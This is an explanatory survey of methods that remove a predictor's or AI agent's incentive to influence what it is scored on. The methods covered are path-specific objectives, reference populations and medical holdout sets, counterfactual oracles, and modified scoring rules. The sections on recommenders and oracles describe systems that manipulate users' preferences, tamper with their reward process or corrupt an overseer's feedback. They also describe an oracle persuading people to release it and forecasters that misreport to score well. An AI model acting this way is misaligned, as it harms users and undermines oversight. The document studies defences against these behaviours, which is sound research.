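An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and earns a reward of 10. A separate "true value" subtracts 11 for barging, which the reward leaves out, so the ordinary agent's true value is −1.

The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and fixes it at "on the path" when scoring its plans. Barging doesn't clear the way in that calculation, so barging and then taking the short way earns 0. The agent therefore takes the long way, which earns 1.

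| Agent | Behavior | Ordinary return | Path-specific score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent never received the penalty for barging. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could easily have written one in this case, but the method is meant for variables where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

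The last row shows how the agent responds to changes that it didn't plan. When a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent takes the short way, because the person is no longer blocking it. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, and an agent that refused the short way would have a lower true value. The protection is limited, however, since the agent has no reason to help the person out of the river, just as it has no reason to push them in.

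### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where population-based training selects among recommenders. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that it is fair for a service to win loyal users by serving them well.

They changed only the score used to select recommenders. Each recommender was scored on the clicks it would have got if users' interests had developed without its influence, instead of the clicks it actually got. The fixed-value version kept interests as they were at the start. The policy baseline simulated how interests would have changed under uniformly random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favorite subject grew slightly at every step.

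Over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. The recommenders were about as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, and each version added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed as quickly as before, which the researchers intended.

Users' interests still drifted, as they did when articles were chosen at random, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Their interests are therefore unstable by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, and removing the incentive isn't enough to protect them.

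The experiment is good evidence that the selection score caused part of the drift. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would work for a real service, because the researchers could look up every user's interests and rerun the simulation under a different policy, which a firm can't do.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several older methods follow the same scheme. Most address reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. In those methods, that process is the delicate state.

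| Proposal | Delicate state | What replaces the agent's own influence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | Preferences as a separate model learned them beforehand |
| Current-reward-function optimization | Reward process | The present reward function, applied to future states |
| Counterfactual reward | Reward process | The reward function that would have resulted from default behavior |
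| Decoupled approval | Reward process | Feedback on a different action, drawn from the same policy |
| Context swapping | Anything a learner changes | Another copy of the environment |

Everitt and colleagues proposed the frozen preference model for recommenders, which predicts clicks from the reader's original preferences. The recommender maximizes these predicted clicks instead of the real ones, so it isn't rewarded for changing the reader's preferences. Because the model has to predict what the reader would click on with their original preferences, its training data must not contain the effects of earlier posts. One way to ensure this is to train the model on how many clicks each post gets when it is offered alone.

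A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post doubts that this is practical. Learning from one post per user would work, but it would discard most of the data and could make recommendations much worse. With so little data on each person, a service would also have to group similar users together, which would make it hard to separate a user's original opinions from those that earlier posts produced.

In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the overseer gives feedback on an action other than the one the agent took. If the agent's action corrupts the overseer's judgment, the inflated feedback goes to the other action, so it does not reinforce the one that caused the corruption.

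Farquhar and colleagues credit the general idea to a 2016 post by Taylor about maximizing a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel. That post mostly considered single decisions, while their version covers many steps, in which the delicate variables and everything else keep affecting each other. Putting the methods in one scheme also shows that each is safe only if the protected variable is stable, because each only removes the incentive to change it. Stability is more plausible for a reward process that engineers can isolate from the rest of the system than for a person's preferences.

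### Effects that no experiment can separate

Experiments can't measure the path-specific score over more than one step. Suppose an article persuades a reader to come back tomorrow. The return visit leads to more clicks, which should count. It also exposes the reader to more articles that change their opinions, and clicks gained through those changes shouldn't count. To measure the score directly, an experimenter would need the reader to come back with the opinions they would have had if they had stayed away.

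Farquhar and colleagues take this result from a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. The problem arises whenever an action affects a variable that then affects the reward through both a path that counts and one that doesn't. A designer can still calculate the score in a simulator, or estimate it from assumptions about how people would have behaved if events had gone differently. Carey cites the user model that Carroll and colleagues built in 2022 as one set of such assumptions, though the model was least accurate at forecasting natural preferences.

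Penalties on influence have an advantage here. Carey notes that a penalty can compare the distribution of users' opinions under two policies, without an estimate of what any particular user's opinions would have been. An experiment with two groups of users can measure the difference between the distributions.

A bad estimate of Z_ā doesn't restore the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. A recommender that uses such an estimate has no incentive to manipulate people, but it may still give them poor recommendations.

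### Deciding what to protect

Someone has to draw the diagram and decide which variables are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. It is also partly technical, because it isn't obvious how to divide a person's mind into variables or how to observe them.

Their experiment shows how much the choice of protected variables matters. They left loyalty unprotected, and in this simulation, changes in loyalty shrink the audience to a single type of user. With loyalty unprotected, Krueger and colleagues' media outlet would also keep its incentive to drive moderate readers away, since it becomes more accurate when they leave. Also protecting loyalty would remove that incentive, but the objective would then not reward the service for winning readers by serving them better.

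### Harm without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the method can fail even when the designer protects the right variable. Their example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. A patent filing describes matching a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon, so that the new player loses, blames the weapon and buys one. To prevent this, a designer protects the player's ranking of the weapons and has the matchmaking system predict purchases from the original ranking.

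This works if the choice is between an ordinary longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either opponent that swords are useful. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it gains nothing by showing the player the expensive one.

If an opponent uses an equally expensive mace instead of the flashy sword, watching them also teaches the player how to fight with a mace, so skill and ranking change together.

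| Opponent's weapon | Player's new skill | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Both equal | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace, with the original ranking restored | Mace | Both equal | Never observed |

The system needs a prediction for the last row, but the data contain no such players, and two different rules fit the data perfectly. If the system has learned that purchases follow the ranking, it predicts a longsword, and the protection works. If it has learned that purchases follow skill, it predicts a mace and keeps matching new players with mace-wielding opponents. Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever a protected variable has mutual information with an unprotected one, meaning that knowing one tells you something about the other.

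More data might fill in the last row, but that data might come from unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then choose opponents for everybody based on what this artist did.

The example combines two problems that call for different remedies. Players who have learned to use a mace may really prefer it, even if they think the weapons are equally good. The system is then influencing purchases through skill, which the designer left unprotected. If they don't prefer it, the objective is right but the prediction is wrong. The designer could find out which is true by teaching some players to use the mace in a tutorial, without a humiliating defeat, and seeing what they buy.

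One commenter proposes protecting skill as well. That would deal with this case, but the designer might then keep finding other variables that stand in for the ranking. Protecting all of them would gradually remove the system's ability to increase purchases, and the commenter observes that it would then be simpler to choose opponents at random.

The researchers who proposed the incentive test accepted, in reply to the post, that an agent without a control incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect. They had already added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The researchers agreed that there might be "some interesting subtleties", but the exchange ended without a solution.

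Farquhar and colleagues treat the argument as a question about stability. In their example, the content that a user would find most interesting, given their present views, would also radicalize them. A path-specific recommender would show it because the user wants it now. Farquhar and colleagues leave such side effects to future work.

The assistant that persuades Derek to become a poet is a similar case. It is scored by his natural preferences, a method that Carroll and colleagues (2024) place in the same class as the path-specific objective. Derek's changed preferences don't affect the assistant's score, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive over them. It still changes them, because writing poetry scores well by the preferences he would otherwise have had.

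### Later work on the test

Carey's thesis defines a concept for influence of this kind, the impact incentive. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it, whether or not the agent gains from the movement. Under the graphical test, an impact incentive is possible whenever the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even if the variable has no effect on the utility. Almost any useful recommender affects both clicks and opinions, so a diagram can hardly ever rule out harmful side effects, and a developer has to measure them.

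The thesis also shows that the original test can give two answers for the same program. The example, which Carey credits to Paul Christiano, is a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward will follow each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows an agent choosing actions to get reward, the path from action to reward runs through the future state of the world, so the agent has an incentive to control that state. But the diagram could instead show only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent. The estimate depends on the present state and the action, so the future state is no longer on the path, and any effect on it counts as a side effect. The program behaves identically in both cases, and its influence on the future may be just as finely tuned to its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same difficulty in systems where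 one network chooses actions and another evaluates them.

The diagram therefore has to include everything that shapes the agent, including outer loops, which are easy to leave out. In the news service, each training update uses only the present click, so a diagram of a single update shows no path from a user's changed interests to the recommender's reward. The path appears when the diagram includes the selection among recommenders every ten steps, which is where Farquhar and colleagues applied their objective.

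## Training and scoring on people the predictor has not influenced

A path-specific objective depends on an estimate of what people would have done without the predictor's influence. Developers can sometimes observe this instead, by withholding the predictions from some people and computing the loss only on them. These people form a reference population. If D₀ is the distribution of their data, training minimizes

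Risk(θ, D₀)

instead of the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)). The parameters now appear only once, because the predictor no longer affects the data that determine its loss.

In the drug example, the company would still publish its forecast but score it on patients who never hear it. Those patients recover 70% of the time whatever the company publishes. A forecast of 85% would make the other patients easier to predict, but that wouldn't improve the company's score, so its best forecast is 70%. The company doesn't need a formula for how patients respond, a measure of distance or a penalty weight.

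### Keeping influence out of the reference population

The method fails to the extent that the forecast influences the reference population. For example, if the reference patients hear about the forecast from other patients and respond to it, though less strongly, a company that takes their response into account will still exaggerate.

| Reference patients' response, relative to other patients' | Best-scoring forecast |
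|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| One tenth as strong | 70.6% |
| Half as strong | 74.3% |
| Equally strong | 85.0% |

A small leak therefore leaves only a small incentive, at least in this model.

Leaks can come from people who talk to each other, as in Twitter's comparison of feeds, or from shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment on a large recommendation system in which a new algorithm led one group of users to view more recent posts. The control group's algorithm was unchanged, but it was learning from the first group's behavior, so the control group began to view more recent posts too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) warns of the same problem in a field experiment on a video platform, and therefore treats its estimates as lower bounds. Avoiding this leak requires giving the reference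 users either no recommender or one that learns only from them.

Tsoy and colleagues analyze scoring forecasts on people who have not yet had time to react to them, which could happen when a service updates its forecasts faster than people respond. This removes the incentive to exaggerate if there is only one forecast, but with two the incentive returns, because the first forecast changes the people on whom the second is scored. If the second forecast's error counts 90% as much as the first's, the drug company does best to publish 75.9% and then 71.8%. The second forecast is true only because the first one raised the recovery rate.

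The predictor must also be unable to distinguish people in the reference population from everyone else. Otherwise it could forecast accurately for the reference population while its other forecasts went unchecked. Any selection among predictors has to use the reference score too, or it will reward influence again.

### Holding patients out of a risk score

The most developed proposals come from medicine, where doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat. Successful treatment lowers the risk of patients with high scores. A model retrained on their records will underestimate the risk of similar patients, who may then go untreated.

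Repeated retraining doesn't necessarily correct this. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The risk score might settle at 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a score of 50% would have prompted.

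One proposal is to choose a random holdout set of patients for whom doctors receive no score. Their doctors rely on ordinary judgment and can give them the same treatments as anyone else. Developers then retrain the score only on the holdout set. This is meant to keep the score accurate, but it also means that training does not reward the score for changing how doctors treat other patients.

Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute for a random sample, because doctors may have used the score to decide not to treat them.

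A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

cost(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on n people. The cost is lowest when

k₁ − k₂(n) = (N − n) × (−k₂′(n)).

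The left side is the harm from holding out one more patient, and the right side is the benefit to everyone else from the slightly better score.

If k₂(n) has the form c + a/n, the best size is

n = √(aN ÷ (k₁ − c)).

A population 100 times larger then needs a holdout set only ten times larger, so the share of patients without a score falls to a tenth of what it was.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it only to some women, and they use a score called ASPRE to help choose them. The researchers consider a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that developers update every five years, so N is about 400,000. They count each case of pre-eclampsia as one unit of harm.

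One of their two estimation methods gives a best holdout size of 10,271, with 8,172 expected cases over the five years. The other gives 13,313, with 8,164 cases. The curve of expected cases against holdout size is so flat near its minimum that holding out 3,000 more women barely changes the total. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring toward a holdout set that is too large, because the total can rise much faster below the best size than above it.

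The total does not show which women are harmed. The researchers estimate a rate of about 0.022 cases per pregnancy without a score. With 10,271 women held out, their figures imply about 17 additional cases in that group and more than 600 fewer among the other women. These counts are rough because the standard error of the 0.022 estimate is more than half the difference that the score makes. The researchers also had no access to the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with n.

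More generally, they prove that with holdout sets and frequent enough updates, the excess cost compared with using a perfect score can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). The excess grows at least in proportion to N if developers never update the score, or if they retrain it on patients whose doctors have seen it. The proof assumes that patients' risks change gradually and that the squared error of a new score shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the model can't represent the true risks no matter how much data it has, the excess grows in proportion to N even with a holdout set.

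### The ethical cost

A clinical trial is justified when doctors don't know which treatment is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that a holdout set lacks this justification. If the score works, the patients in the holdout set go without something useful, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to use it.

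They compare three ways of choosing the patients.

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients, without asking them | Represents the population | Patients don't consent |
| Whole hospitals or areas, chosen at random | Everyone in one place gets the same care | Care depends on where a patient lives, and the places may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Patients consent | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the score may be wrong for some groups |

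Choosing whole hospitals also helps because doctors who use a score for some patients may learn what it responds to and apply that knowledge to the rest. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider such leaks a minor problem for accuracy, since lasting changes in doctors' habits are part of the medical practice that the next score has to describe. The leak matters more when the goal is to remove an incentive, because it lets the score affect the data used to grade it. Keeping the two groups under different doctors would reduce the leak.

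Chislett and colleagues argue that whether a holdout set is acceptable depends on the score. SPARRA estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners have time to form their own view, so withholding the score probably does little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimates for hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to possible sepsis, which can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set indefensible there, even with volunteers. But inaccurate scores also do the most harm where missing scores are dangerous, so the systems that most need accurate retraining are often the ones where a holdout set is hardest to justify.

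Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer the general ethical objection by arguing that the alternatives spread the harm across all patients. The argument is reasonable when the harm to each held-out patient is small, but weaker when a few people, chosen without their consent, might die so that the score improves for others.

SPARRA also shows the problem with not setting aside a group in advance. Its third version went into use in 2012, and GPs throughout Scotland can see its scores. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained the fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018, when the third version could have affected any group of patients. The new version therefore estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the old one. If it simply replaced the old version, it could underestimate the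 risk of patients the old one had helped.

As a workaround, Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. In their tests, this made the predictions only slightly less accurate. Showing the higher score protects against underestimating risk, but it doesn't recover what the risk would be if doctors had no score.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply the idea to individual answers from an oracle, which they define as an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is so capable that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from its restrictions.

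Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only after an erasure event, which happens at random and with a small probability. When it happens, nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and grades the answer against it. On every other occasion, the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, o is the answer, F is the true value, and S is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast against what happened. With a suitable S, the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

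In their example, investors and customers respond to a forecast of a company's profit. One company will make 6 if nobody reads the forecast. If people do read it,

profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × forecast.

Suppose that 1% of answers are erased and that the score is the negative of the squared error.

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Squared error after an erasure | Average loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|
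| 6 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 3.24 | 0.032 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 20.25 | 0.203 |

An oracle graded on answers that people had read would give a self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. The counterfactual oracle, which is graded only on answers nobody had read, forecasts 6. If the designers graded both kinds of answer and rewarded accuracy equally, the best forecast would be about 10.2, and most of the protection would be lost.

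The erasure probability doesn't change which answer is best, because it multiplies every answer's score equally. But a low probability slows the oracle's learning. At 1%, 1,000 questions produce only about ten graded answers. A low probability also makes the design more fragile. If a perfect answer to an erased question earns one point, it is worth 0.01 points on average. A manipulative answer that could earn a point on just 2% of the occasions when people read it would be worth almost twice as much.

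Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero on the forecasts that were erased, but not on those that people read. By their formula, the mean squared error on the forecasts people read settles at about 19, because each of those companies makes 30% more than the network predicts. The experiment demonstrates the principle but provides little evidence about capable systems, since the network could manipulate people only through a single number.

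The design also limits people to questions whose answers the automated system can grade when nobody has acted on them. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle might forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer and that answer influences the outcome.

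The causal influence diagrams used for path-specific objectives can represent this design. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy affects the reward, so no path leads from the answer through the first copy to the reward.

Erasing answers deprives some people of useful predictions, as a medical holdout set does. If the oracle warns of accidents and 1% of its answers are erased, one warning in 100 reaches nobody. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the system has to work out what would happen without readers instead of observing it.

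### Scoring on the original distribution

A developer can also train a model on data that earlier models have influenced but grade it on D(0), the distribution that existed before any model was in use. In *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli study how well a ridge penalty can correct for the earlier models' influence. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the model's squared coefficients, so it pulls them toward zero.

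Take a model with one variable, x, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The outcome is

y = θ*x + bθx + noise,

where θ* is the true coefficient, θ is the coefficient of the model in use, and b is the strength of the feedback. If λ is the weight of the ridge penalty, each round of retraining gives

new θ = (θ* + b × old θ) ÷ (1 + λ),

and the coefficient settles at

θ = θ* ÷ (1 + λ − b).

Suppose each step up in a house's size adds $10,000 to its price, and a property website publishes the model's estimates. Sellers respond by adding 30% of the model's estimate of a step's value, so b is 0.3.

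| Round of training | Coefficient without a penalty | Coefficient with a ridge weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First, on the original data | $10,000 | $7,692 |
| Second | $13,000 | $9,467 |
| Third | $13,900 | $9,877 |
| Eventually | $14,286 | $10,000 |

Without a penalty, feedback inflates the coefficient to 1.43 times its true value. A ridge weight of 0.3 exactly cancels the feedback.

The inflated model would pass an ordinary test because sellers now charge $14,286 per step, so its only error on its own data is noise. The developer can detect the inflation only by testing the model on the original distribution. Retraining does not reward the model for raising prices, but the feedback still builds up from one round to the next.

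A single ridge weight can't correct several coefficients with different amounts of feedback. Suppose two independent variables each have variance 1 and the same true coefficient, but their feedback is 0.5 and 0.1, respectively.

| Feedback | Coefficient without a penalty | Coefficient with a ridge weight of 0.3 | Weight that would restore the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 times the true value | 1.25 times | 0.5 |
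| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 0.83 times | 0.1 |

The penalty leaves the first coefficient too high and pushes the second too low. The paper shows that when feedback is weak and the variables are independent with equal variances, the best weight is roughly the average feedback. The remaining error is then roughly proportional to the variance of the feedback across variables. Correlations between variables can also prevent a full correction. A developer could give each variable its own penalty, but would have to know how strongly people respond to each variable. The ridge method is attractive largely because it avoids such detailed estimates.

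If people react against the model, b is negative and the coefficient is too small. The best ridge weight is then also negative, which rewards large coefficients.

These results assume plenty of data. When coefficients outnumber examples, the best weight still rises with the feedback if the data contain little noise, but falls if they contain a lot. Both patterns appeared in real data with simulated feedback. The best weight rose with the feedback for house prices and law students' grades with 4,000 examples per round, but fell for the students' grades with only 100 examples. A developer who knows that feedback exists but not how noisy the data are may therefore adjust the penalty in the wrong direction. Choosing the weight by testing would require data from the original distribution, so a ridge penalty doesn't remove the need for a reference population.

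### Predictions about a world without predictions

A predictor trained or scored on people it has not influenced describes how people behave without its predictions, so it may be wrong about people who receive them. With the ridge penalty, the property website's model values a step at $10,000, but the influence of its own estimates brings the actual price to $13,000.

Some decisions call for a prediction of what would happen if the prediction had no influence. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the patient's risk without additional treatment, and a warning about a future accident should describe what would happen if nobody acted on the warning.

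Other decisions depend on what will happen after people act on the score. Liley and colleagues note that besides guiding GPs, SPARRA scores can help the health service estimate future demand. A GP needs to know a patient's risk if no one acts on the score, while a hospital planning its beds needs to know how many patients will be admitted after GPs have acted. No single score can serve both purposes if the GPs' interventions work. The health service could produce two scores by training one model on a holdout set and another on everyone else.

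*Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* acknowledges that scoring a predictor on the original distribution may mean ignoring how society has changed. Some of those changes have nothing to do with the predictor, so data from before its launch gradually become outdated, though this can take years. Liley and colleagues trained a version of their model on records up to May 2014 and found that it predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015.

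A live reference population keeps up with such changes but is harder to maintain. People leave, and those who stay may be the ones who least mind going without the predictions. Huszár and colleagues describe how Twitter added new members to its chronological group by randomly assigning some new accounts to it at creation, for the life of the account. This replaces people who leave but doesn't prevent leaks. Whether such a group counts as uninfluenced depends on the choice of baseline.

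### Using held-back users to increase influence

Data from a reference population can also be used to train a system to have more influence. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) does this with data that Spotify already collects by randomly withholding some recommendations. The aim is to avoid wasting recommendation space on music that a listener would have played anyway.

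For each listener and item, the model estimates the probability p₁ that the listener will play the item after seeing a recommendation and the probability p₀ that the listener will play it without one. Spotify then shows the recommendation only if p₁ is above one threshold and p₀ is below another. This rule favors recommendations that change what people do.

Spotify counts plays for minutes or hours after a recommendation, but for two days when it withholds one, because people take longer to find music by themselves. The difference p₁ − p₀ is therefore not a valid measure of a recommendation's effect, and the two thresholds avoid the need to calculate it.

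In a test on millions of users, adding the second threshold cut the number of recommendations by 7.1%, with no statistically significant fall in the time people spent on recommended content. The size of the cut depends on where Vlontzos and colleagues set the thresholds, so it doesn't justify their inference that the other 93% of recommendations were already leading people to content they wouldn't have found.

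Helping people find unfamiliar music is a mild form of influence, and many listeners presumably want it. But the method would work the same way for political videos or gambling offers. Training only on the held-back cases does not reward the recommender for changing people, whereas selecting for a high p₁ and a low p₀ directly favors such changes.

The held-back cases are also not a full reference population, because Spotify withholds only particular recommendations. The same listener may still receive others, and p₀ includes the effects of everything the service has recommended before.

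## Designing scoring rules that do not reward influence

Sometimes nobody can be kept from seeing a forecast. For example, if a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, the forecast reaches all the bank's customers, and there is only one outcome to score. Another approach is to change the scoring rule so that a forecaster gains nothing by influencing the outcome.

### What a proper scoring rule rewards

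A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome expects the best score from reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects the best score only from reporting 70%.

| Forecast | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry | Expected error |
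|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Another strictly proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Developers use it to train language models.

Under every strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score rises as the forecast probability approaches at least one extreme. This is harmless for rain, because the forecaster can't affect the weather, but it gave the drug company a reason to exaggerate.

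Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, calculate how far this pulls a forecast from the truth. Write f(p) for the probability that results from publishing the forecast p. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, which under a strictly proper rule is the same as being performatively stable. They prove that, for almost any smooth response, the best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is not self-consistent. With two outcomes, it satisfies

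p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) ÷ G″(p),

where f′(p) is the strength of the forecast's influence, G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecast of p, and the primes mark derivatives. The left side is the forecast's error. On the right, only the ratio G′ ÷ G″ depends on the scoring rule.

For squared error, the ratio is p − 50%. The drug company's influence is 0.3 and it scores best by publishing 85%, so its forecast is 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points too high, as before. For the log score, the ratio is never more than about 22 points. The company then scores best by publishing about 79.5%, which is 6.6 points too high, so changing the rule reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

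### Two outcomes and more than two

With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how strong the influence is. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which G′(p) grows exponentially, for example as e^(Kp), which makes the ratio 1/K everywhere. With K = 30, the drug company's best forecast is 71.4%, one percentage point above the resulting recovery rate.

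The drawback is that accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 30, a small mistake is penalized about 150 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes K = 300, which raises the factor to about 5 × 10²¹. Training with such a rule would give a model almost no incentive to be accurate near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

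With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. The proof starts from a set of forecasts that would all earn the same score if they were true. It then constructs a world in which moving from one of these forecasts to another shifts the real probabilities in a direction that earns a higher score. The forecaster gains more from this shift than it loses by being wrong. But the proof establishes only a small unavoidable error, about 1.3% of the strength of the influence when the influence is weak, so it doesn't show that large errors are inevitable.

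Simulations with squared error give a better idea of the usual size of the error. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses for forecasts with five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished in time. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100 (median 0.076). Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.100. The error depended somewhat more on how far the self-consistent forecast was from equal probabilities than on the strength of the influence. Real responses may not be linear or random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

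### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

The scoring rule matters less if training treats the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. These procedures include repeated retraining, gradient descent on each observed outcome, and prediction markets in which every trader is small. Repeated retraining is certain to converge if any change in the forecast moves the outcome by a smaller amount.

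A training algorithm loses this protection if it learns from the effects of its own forecasts, as the one Tsoy and colleagues simulated does. An outer loop can also remove the protection.

A self-consistent forecast can still be harmful when there are several. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their formula for the readers' response is

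f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has three self-consistent forecasts. The table adds two others that score well.

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run that results | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system that maximizes its score predicts a bank run with certainty, and a run nearly always follows. Training that ignores the forecast's effect avoids this, but the final forecast depends on the initial one. Repeated retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to a forecast of 10%, and from any forecast above 60% it leads to one of 90%, which is honest but probably ruins the bank.

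Oesterheld and colleagues still consider such training safer, because nothing in it is designed to select the more extreme forecast. They suggest using it only where exactly one forecast is self-consistent and that forecast is desirable.

There may also be no forecast that stays accurate once people act on it. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no forecast can be accurate. Gradient descent would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The forecast with the lowest expected error is exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care.

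### Forecasting each possible response

The intensive care unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Forecasts of 20% and 90% are then both correct whatever the staff decide. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it is conditioned on. No weaker condition guarantees this if the designer knows only which variables affect which.

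Conditional forecasts bring a new problem, because only the forecast for the chosen action is ever tested. Suppose a doctor will prescribe whichever of two drugs has the higher forecast recovery rate. Drug A cures 50% of patients and drug B cures 25%. An honest forecaster gets A prescribed and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for A gets B prescribed and has an error of only 0.1875, because B's results are easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie about A. (Boeken and colleagues adapt these numbers from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster.)

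Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules and offer two ways around it. One rewards the forecaster according to how good the outcome is for the decision maker and adds a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. Hudson objects to this kind of reward because it requires the decision maker to write down what they value, and because outcomes could change those values or the decision maker's ability to report them.

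The other way is to estimate how wrong the forecast was and leave out how unpredictable the outcome was. If n patients receive the same drug under the same forecast, the penalty is

(share who recovered − forecast)² − share who recovered × (1 − share who recovered) ÷ (n − 1).

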